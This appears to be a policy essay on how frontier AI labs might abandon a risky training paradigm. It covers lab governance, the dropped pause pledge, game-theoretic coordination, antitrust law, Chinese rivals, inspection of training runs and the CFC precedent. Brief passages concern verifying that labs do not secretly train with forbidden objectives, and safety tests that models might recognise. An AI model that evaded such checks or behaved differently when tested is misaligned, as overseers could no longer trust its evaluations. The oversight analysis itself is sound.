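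People find it especially hard to accept bad news about a decision they made themselves. Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, showed this in a 1976 experiment with business students. Some students chose which of two company divisions should receive research money, while others learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had performed and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, several million more than any other group. Staw called this escalation of commitment.

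The students were spending imaginary money, but Staw and two colleagues later found a similar pattern in California banks. The banks tended to recognise more of their bad loans after senior managers left, presumably because the new managers had less reason to defend those loans. The founders and chief scientists of AI labs have staked their careers on the current paradigm, so they may be inclined to fund another fix each time one fails.

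Itamar Simonson and Staw tested ways to reduce this tendency in 1992. Two that helped were setting a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it, and judging people on how well they had made a decision instead of how it turned out. A lab could apply both by publishing its threshold before testing a fix and making sure that researchers who report a failure don't suffer for it.

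## Who could order the change

A lab's executives and researchers make the day-to-day decisions about how to train its models. If they agree that a training method should be abandoned, they can start replacing it. The change is harder if they disagree among themselves or with the lab's directors, owners or staff.

### Anthropic's trustees, founders and employees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its mission. This duty protects directors who choose a safer but less profitable method, though it does little to make them choose it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and at a listed company of Anthropic's size, those suing must together own at least $2 million of stock.

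Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give more weight to its mission. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds one Class T share, which pays no dividends but lets the Trust elect four of the seven directors. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the Trust would gain this power over time.

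The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). They therefore had a majority for only about a month before they were back to three out of six directors.

The Trust's existing trustees choose new ones for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Four of the five places are filled. The current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). None of them made a career in AI research, so they would need advice on whether a model's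 faults were fixable or inherent to its training. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a different special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and so decides who fills the other three board seats. Any four of the seven control it (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary Class A shares, so public investors could decide the result. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

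Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. If a change of method went badly and the share price halved, each would lose more than $10 billion on paper. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the loss on the shares they kept would be about $2 billion.

Employees other than the co-founders hold Class E shares, which have votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz's reading of the filing is right, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, so these votes could decide a dispute.

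### A contested decision at Anthropic

Suppose the four Class T directors become convinced that Anthropic should move its main models to a new training objective, and the founders disagree. The trustees can't order the change themselves and have to work through the directors they elect. Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

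If all seven seats are filled, those directors can win a board vote four to three. If one of their seats is empty, the vote is tied at three to three. Under the company's charter before the share sale, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director without a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could have used that vote to defeat the proposal, so a delay in filling one seat can matter as much as the Trust's formal powers.

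If the proposal passes, the board can instruct Amodei to carry it out and replace him if he refuses. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help them at this point, because it carries no vote on the Class T directors. Their remaining option is to win over enough employees to overrule the Trust. The employees would be choosing between the founders they work for and trustees most of them have probably never met, in a vote that could affect the value of their shares.

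Other disputes would probably go differently:

| Who wants the change | Who objects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The founders and the Class T directors | Public shareholders and suppliers | The change goes ahead, though investors may sell and suppliers may hold back some money |
| The founders | The Class T directors | The directors can block it, unless the founders and employees overrule the Trust |
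| Four founders | The other three founders | The four control the Class F vote, but the chief executive and the board still run the company |
| Safety researchers | The founders and the Class T directors | The researchers can't order anything, but they can argue, speak publicly or resign |

The structure makes a change fairly easy if the founders want it and very hard if they don't. Outside investors have little say. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their class of stock has no vote on general matters. Suppliers can still apply some pressure through their contractual rights, although Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that anyone has used them. Google's leverage has shrunk. It bought about $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public, which left $10 billion of conditional financing that it could still withhold, down from $20 billion.

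Critics doubted the Trust's independence long before the founders got their special share. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had described "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* found the voting thresholds in the company's legal documents. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the Trust. A power to remove the trustees is a sensible precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it also means the trustees can't rely on winning a serious dispute with stockholders.

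### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has the formal power to appoint and remove every director of the company's commercial business, though it owns only 26% of it (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). That business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

OpenAI also gave undertakings to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had reviewed the restructuring. Under its agreement with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the undertakings require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

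If a change of training objective counts as a safety question, OpenAI's directors couldn't reject a safer method just because it would earn less. They could still reject it because they doubted it would work, or because they thought a weaker OpenAI would have less influence over how AI turned out. A director who cared mainly about profit could sincerely come to believe either.

The committee's power to halt releases is also better suited to stopping a model than to starting a new kind of research. In theory, the committee could block every model built with the current method until management tried another. But ordinarily an internal group assesses the risks, and then Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee would have to overrule them repeatedly.

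Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote. Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on people's preferences, so at least one foundation director has firsthand knowledge of the current paradigm.

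Even with the formal power to do so, a board can't run a lab if nearly all its employees are prepared to leave. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how staff would react to a safety order.

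The undertakings could also change. One expert told Fortune that if the structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes an unusual commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Some rivals could now argue that they meet this condition, but OpenAI has shown no sign of helping any of them.

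The clause would do little to help a safer method at an early stage. LawZero, for example, probably shares most of the values in the charter, but it can't afford to train a frontier model and so can't come close to winning. To help a project like that, a clause would have to apply when the research looked promising, years before the project was about to succeed.

### Companies with a controlling founder

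Other frontier labs belong to companies that one or two people control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has special voting shares at SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, according to Webull. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's leaders tried for years to get more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. Demis Hassabis could propose a new training method, but he would need Alphabet's support to replace the models that Google's products use.

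A controlling founder can push through an expensive change that investors dislike. Zuckerberg did this at Meta, whose virtual reality division lost more than $10 billion in 2021 and again in 2022, when the company's share price fell by almost two-thirds. One investor published an open letter asking him to cut the spending. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people across the company but kept the project going, and the division lost even more the next year.

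Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality is good evidence that a founder who believed in a safer method could pay for it through several bad years. But he expected virtual reality to make money eventually, whereas a safer method might always make less. A founder with this much control can also cancel the change a year later, and nobody inside the company can force an unwilling founder to make it.

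### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known advance commitment to put safety ahead of progress. In September 2023, it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined safety levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The policy said that these levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this commitment to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast.

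Anthropic's board could amend the policy, so the company could release itself from the commitment. In February 2026 it replaced the commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its seven founders, told Time in explaining the decision that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the world would be no safer if one company paused while the others kept moving quickly. He described the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety.

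In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an engineer who had recommended the company to others accepts Kaplan's logic but finds it worrying. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it the same month it raised money at $380 billion. The engineer argues that even a sincere commitment won't survive once it becomes a disadvantage, but doesn't claim that the valuation caused the change.

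Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so Kaplan's reason for dropping it applied then too. The company may reasonably have hoped at the time that rivals or governments would adopt equally strict rules, but if the promise depended on that, Anthropic should have stated it in the policy.

A June 2026 report co-written by Jack Clark, another founder, did state such a condition. According to Tech Trenches, the report said Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The essay argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because one competitor will always refuse. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic has now unilaterally delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. But a six-week delay is much easier for a company to accept than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised.

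The criticism became much more public just before Anthropic's IPO. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the dropped commitment to pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported over 1,000 signatures within a week.

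The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they agree more about Anthropic's inconsistency than about what it should do instead. The statement had no obvious effect on investors, who paid more than expected for the shares the next day. Public criticism can damage a lab's reputation and perhaps its recruitment, but these critics have no vote at Anthropic.

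### Whether staff could force a change

Labs depend heavily on a few thousand skilled people, who can leave. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

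On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio published a general appeal to lab employees, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio has an interest in the outcome because his organization, LawZero, could use people who leave, but the appeal also fits his long-standing view that the labs' current methods are dangerous.

The main objection is that departures remove cautious researchers. Suppose 450 of a lab's 1,000 researchers want a safer training method. If 150 of them resign, supporters drop from 45% of the researchers to 35%. Those who stay are less likely to report a warning sign, argue against a risky training run or volunteer for a trial of another method. At Anthropic, their votes could also help the founders overrule the Trust.

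The case for cautious employees staying is weaker if they have no influence anyway. Someone who stays may spend years improving the present method while telling themselves that they'll object when it matters. Their salary, shares and friendships give them reasons to delay objecting. People who leave can speak more freely and work on alternatives, although they lose access to the strongest models and to the lab's knowledge of those models.

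A joint threat to leave is more powerful than a series of resignations, because management can still prevent the loss by giving in. OpenAI's employees used such a threat to get their chief executive back within four days. But they all wanted the same simple thing, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Researchers who wanted a new training objective would first have to agree on which one, and the change could reduce the value of their own shares. AI is also doing more of the labs' research, so the threat will probably weaken as companies need fewer people.

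Staff can also block a change towards safety. If a board ordered a switch to Scientist AI, experts in reinforcement learning might move to a rival where their skills were worth more. A board would need the support of the people who train the models before giving the order.

### What would make a promise credible

The history of Anthropic's policy suggests that a lab's promise to change its training method would need to be hard for the lab to undo. Anthropic could put the commitment in its certificate of incorporation and require the Trust's consent to any amendment. The certificate already protected the Class T share in this way before the share sale. The founders and employees might still be able to overrule the Trust, but they would have to do so openly, and the company would have to explain the decision to the public.

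The trigger should be specific, such as a failure rate on a secret test, and the lab should say in advance what happens if the result is unclear. Otherwise an unclear result will probably leave the old method in place.

Someone other than the chief executive has to judge whether the lab has reached the trigger. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic have some of the necessary access, but a judge would also need the right to publish and protection from dismissal. The trustees have no financial stake in the answer but lack the expertise to reach it themselves, so the Trust could appoint a technical panel. Its members would need to have no ties to rival labs or to whoever is developing the alternative paradigm.

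The lab should set the money aside while it has plenty. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its share sale, and five per cent of that is $5.9 billion. The company has shown that it can reserve something on this scale by putting 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion at the November 20 price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Shares would be a poor reserve here, though, because their price would probably drop when the lab announced that its main method was unsafe. Cash in an account that management couldn't use for anything else would be much better.

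The lab also needs to be developing a second method before the trigger is reached. Otherwise it can only stop, and executives facing an indefinite stop will look hard for reasons to doubt the result. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year for three years on an alternative, which would shorten a later switch by one year and so save $24 billion in revenue. The programme pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above 12.5% ($3 billion ÷ $24 billion). Counting harm to outsiders, which this calculation omits, would justify the programme at a much lower probability.

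Members of the second team would also have a reason to notice when the main method was failing. They might exaggerate the method's faults to win more chips and money, and the main team might play those faults down, so neither team should decide whether the lab has reached the trigger.

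## Whether one lab can change when its rivals do not

Even if everyone with power inside a lab agreed on a safer training method, its rivals could keep using the old one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a similar worry about speed, that AI may be safer if every lab slows down together, but a lab that slows alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Whether labs choosing a training method are in one depends on the size of the alignment tax and how much of the danger they bear themselves.

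### Two labs and two methods

This example uses two hypothetical labs of equal size, each earning $10 billion a year before the effects below. All figures are in billions of dollars a year.

- A lab that changes its method pays an alignment tax, which is 5 in one version and 1 in the other.
- If only one lab changes, customers take another 2 of its profit to the rival.
- If both labs keep the old method, accidents cost each of them an expected 8. If only one keeps it, accidents cost each of them 6, because that lab now serves some of the other's customers with the dangerous method. If neither keeps it, accidents cost nothing.

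The table shows what one lab earns.

| This lab's choice | Rival keeps the old method | Rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old method | 2 | 6 |
| Change, with a tax of 5 | −3 | 5 |
| Change, with a tax of 1 | 1 | 9 |

With a tax of 5, each lab does better by keeping the old method, whether its rival keeps it too (2 against −3) or changes (6 against 5). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs keep the old method and earn 2 each, although they would earn 5 each if both changed.

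With a tax of 1, the lab still prefers to keep the old method if its rival does, but prefers to change if its rival changes (a payoff of 9 rather than 6). Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which neither lab has a reason to change first or to go back once both have changed.

The dilemma becomes an assurance game when the tax falls below 4. At exactly 4, a lab whose rival has changed earns 6 whether it changes too or keeps the old method. A larger shared risk has the same effect as a smaller tax. Suppose the loss when one lab keeps the old method is always three-quarters of the loss when both do. With a tax of 5, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the loss when both labs keep the old method rises from 8 to above about 9.3. With a tax of 1, each lab would change even if its rival never did, provided that loss were above 12.

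These figures include only the harm the labs themselves bear. Making labs liable for harm to outsiders could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even if the technology did not improve.

In an assurance game, a lab's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. With a tax of 1, changing is worthwhile if the lab thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to change too. With a tax of 3, the likelihood has to be above 75%. Changing is harder to justify when there are more rivals. If it is worthwhile only when all five of a lab's rivals also change, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is only 33%.

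Nobody knows which game the real labs are playing, because nobody has measured the tax at frontier scale. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic offered to pause if competitors verifiably did the same, as a lab in an assurance game would. But the essay also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a lab that continued while others paused could take the lead, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma.

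A change of method could be easier to sustain than a pause. A lab that pauses falls further behind each month, while a lab with a new method can keep improving and selling its models. If the new method made models only slightly less capable or more expensive, competition would be a weaker reason to refuse the change.

### What one lab could achieve alone

In an assurance game, one lab can get both to change without an agreement by changing first. With a tax of 1, the first lab would earn 1 a year instead of 2 until its rival followed. The rival could raise its own earnings from 6 to 9 by following, and the first lab would then earn 9 too. The first lab would therefore lose 1 for each year it waited for its rival and gain 7 for each year afterwards. With a tax of 5, the first lab would lose 5 a year and its rival would have no reason to follow.

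The rival would have to believe that the change was real and that the tax would be small for it too. A working frontier model built with the new method would be much better evidence of this than LawZero's theorem or its planned small experiments. It would also weaken the argument by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind that no alternative comes close to the current paradigm. Amodei's "Race to the Top" expects other companies to adopt safety techniques once a lab publishes them. Rivals copied reasoning models within months, but those models were better products. They would probably be slower to copy a method that made their products worse.

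The main argument against one lab changing alone is that a less cautious lab would take the lead. Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation it considers necessary. It also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up as a result.

Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival has a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful lab switches to a method without this risk, the total falls to 3%. The rival might then gain customers and researchers and move faster, but even if that raised its risk to 3.5%, the switch would still have helped. The switch would do harm only if the rival added more risk than the careful lab had removed, bringing the total above about 4%.

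A careful lab may have reason to continue while its rivals do, because it has less risk of its own to remove by changing. But this argument is convenient for every lab, and they can't all be more careful than their competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that each lab may believe it is the more careful one and conclude that it should keep going.

Switching alone therefore makes most sense for a lab that expects to remain a serious competitor afterwards. If the lab expects the new paradigm to make its models much less competitive, a large public trial would be a better first step, because rivals would learn much of what they needed to know and the lab would keep its customers.

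### Attempts to act together in 2026

Frontier labs made or joined three notable attempts at coordination in 2026. None asked a lab to change its training objective.

In Anthropic's June proposal on the speed of AI development, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. A pause would give alignment research time to catch up, but any lab could then resume with the same training method. Favaro and Clark mention replacing the transformer, but as something AI might need if progress stalled, not as a safety measure.

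The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* noted that no other company had agreed to Anthropic's proposal. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call for a coordinated pause was genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier. Giansiracusa also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never take part.

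Support was much broader by July 28, when employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures soon after its release, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they weren't yet asking anyone to slow down.

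OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count that puts the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz found Musk's company conspicuously missing. In an assurance game with several labs, doubt about whether one of them will cooperate can be enough to discourage the rest.

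The statement also concerned only speed. A lab could fully follow a schedule like those discussed in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* with either training method.

The White House accord came closest to the training process. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on September 29. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

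1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

An auditor could find through this process that a training method kept producing dangerous models. But the company would still decide which method to use, and the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss training methods at those meetings if competition law allows it.

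### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the competitors' reasons. Felstead thinks a court could condemn a joint pause in the same way.

He examines the problem using a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models. Developers resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low. A formal agreement is much riskier, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between. The commitments, notices and penalties that would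 make the scheme work would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

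An agreement to adopt a safer training method is harder to classify under competition law. It wouldn't limit how much the labs produce, but it might make their products worse. The law can also protect competition to develop safer technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. If all the labs adopted one approved method, they might similarly stop looking for a better one.

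On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim the companies coordinated largely on September 12, when leaders of the other companies publicly agreed with Amodei's first essay. Public agreement with an essay seems a weak basis for a conspiracy claim, but the suit may make executives more careful about what they say to each other. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin safety work.

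Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own progress for safety. Felstead likewise sees little legal risk in a lab acting alone. A lab could therefore adopt a new method and publish it, leaving each rival to decide whether to copy it. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a joint promise, but it gives a lab little reason not to change by itself.

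### Chinese developers and open-weight models

American labs could all change their methods and still face competitors abroad. Axios reports that labs and policymakers fear a unilateral American slowdown would give China the lead, and that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. Anyone can download these models and run them without the developer's permission. Customers who disliked an American lab's safer model could switch to a Chinese one, and no later agreement could recall the copies already in use.

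If a lab published the weights of a safer model, such as a Scientist AI, someone could train it further with reinforcement learning and turn it into the kind of agent the lab had wanted to avoid. A lab that wanted rivals to copy its method might do better to publish the training code and test results but keep the weights of its strongest models private.

Lifland thinks an international deal is probably necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. He thinks an early American pause could show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei also wants international coordination, and he welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. The two countries could use it to warn each other about a faulty method,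 but neither would be obliged to stop using that method.

Chinese competition is the strongest argument against one lab switching alone if the new method performs much worse than the old one. If it performed about as well and caused fewer accidents, Chinese developers would have their own reasons to adopt it. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, could also reduce the American labs' disadvantage, because weaker American models would slow foreign developers to the extent that they rely on distillation.

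### Checking how a rival trains

Anthropic thinks secret training runs would be hard to detect, because they are much easier to hide than missile silos and the inputs also have many other uses. Still, a large cluster of chips fills buildings, uses a lot of electricity and leaves purchase records. An inspector can count the chips and estimate how large a run they could support.

Counting a lab's chips would reveal almost nothing about its training objective, because changing the objective barely changes the work the chips do. Two labs could use the same number of chips and as much electricity as each other while one trained an honest predictor and the other trained an agent that seeks rewards.

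An inspector would need access to the training itself. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save snapshots of a model's weights and that the developer keep a record of the training in between. An inspector could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the run and check that they produce the same weights. If a lab divided its run into 1,000 parts and secretly used a forbidden objective in 50 of them, an inspector who repeated 60 parts would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, using 6% of the original computing.

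The lab could still copy the finished model to other machines and train it there, so inspectors would have to account for its other chips. Some violations would leave no trace in the training record. If a lab broke Bengio's rule by keeping whichever finished model its customers liked best, for example, an inspector would need to know how the managers chose it.

Labs would also worry about showing their code and data to a rival's inspectors. Tools that let a lab prove how it used its chips without exposing sensitive information would help. *Biosecurity state capacity*, by oliviahelens, describes a proposal to speed up their development. Before those tools are ready, embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed could do much of the checking at willing labs. A Chinese developer is unlikely to give an American organisation such access, so an international agreement on methods would probably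 need inspectors both governments trusted.

### A law that binds every lab

A law could remove most of the disadvantage of changing, at least within one country. In the two-lab example with a tax of 5, a law that made both labs change would raise their earnings from 2 to 5. A fine of more than 5 a year for keeping the old method would make changing the better choice even for a lab whose rival broke the law. A law would also largely remove the antitrust problem because, as Felstead says, obeying a binding law isn't a conspiracy.

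But lawmakers don't yet have a safer method they could sensibly require. Nobody has shown that Scientist AI works at frontier scale, and a law requiring it could block something better. If a 2022 law had required labs to train models on human feedback, which was the leading technique at the time, it would have obstructed Anthropic's use of AI feedback. An article in Lawfare argues that many bills treat AI as a static technology and may define it in ways that don't fit later models. Standards can also be slow to write; an international standard for managing AI risk took four to five years, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*.

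A required method could also protect the companies that already know how to use it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of promoting safety rules that would protect such companies. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dislikes the idea of any AI regulator. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares such a regulator to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues for approval and a handicap against China.

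These are good reasons not to write one training method into law now, but weaker objections to a law about results. Such a law could require every lab to produce a convincing safety case and let it choose how to do so. Labs could keep the current method if it could meet the standard; otherwise, they would all have to find another at the same time. The weakness of a results-based law is that it depends on tests that models can't recognise.

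Amodei's proposed legislation focuses mostly on results. In June he called for mandatory testing for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposals would also require a risk assessment whenever a company started training a frontier model, and would let the government block training that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency with that power could block a run because of its training objective, without requiring every lab to use the same alternative. Lifland expects many problems with this power but supports it because he trusts companies even less to judge their own risks in the public interest.

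Lawmakers could go further in stages, first requiring labs to keep training records that inspectors can check and paying for large trials of other methods. If a trial showed that another method worked and how much performance would be lost by using it, lawmakers could then ban the specific practice that caused the danger. Banning one practice would leave labs freer to develop new methods than requiring a particular one, but they would have an incentive to find close substitutes that the law didn't cover.

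The United States seems unlikely to ban a training method soon. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An American ban would also leave foreign labs free to use the method, though it could bar them from selling the resulting models to American customers. The 1987 ozone treaty similarly restricted trade with countries that had not joined it. Large businesses would probably comply, but stopping individuals from downloading an open-weight model would be much harder.

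## Industries that replaced a method for safety

Other industries have given up an established method because it was dangerous. All four cases here ended in at least a partial switch, so they can show how industries switch but not how often.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the process, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground.

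DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company pledged in the mid-1970s to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont also asked for a delay of two or three years before any regulation, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

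In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large customers of CFC producers followed. American regulators then restricted CFC aerosols, while European producers went on selling CFCs for them. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

The pressure then eased as scientific reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. It had already found several, including HFC-134a. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But the candidates were either too toxic or too expensive, and customers wouldn't pay more while they could still buy CFCs.

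In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The table shows how DuPont's position changed alongside the evidence, the rules and the substitutes.

| Date | Evidence | Rules | Substitutes | DuPont's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A theory, with no measured loss | Limits on aerosols under discussion | Early research | Keep producing, but promise to stop if the evidence becomes strong |
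| Early 1980s | Predicted loss revised down | Little pressure from the Reagan administration | Several found, none able to compete | Stop funding substitutes |
| September 1986 | Ozone hole, cause disputed | Strict American limits look likely | Possible within about five years | Support international limits |
| 4 March 1988 | Chlorine linked to the hole | Montreal Protocol signed, requiring a 50% cut by 2000 | In development | Refuse to stop |
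| 24 March 1988 | Measured losses of 1.7–3% over the Northern Hemisphere | No change | No change | Stop making CFCs |

On 4 March, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. He wrote that the evidence did not yet point "to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a highly critical case study of the company. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, then published its measurements of ozone loss. DuPont reversed its decision three weeks after Heckert's reply, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

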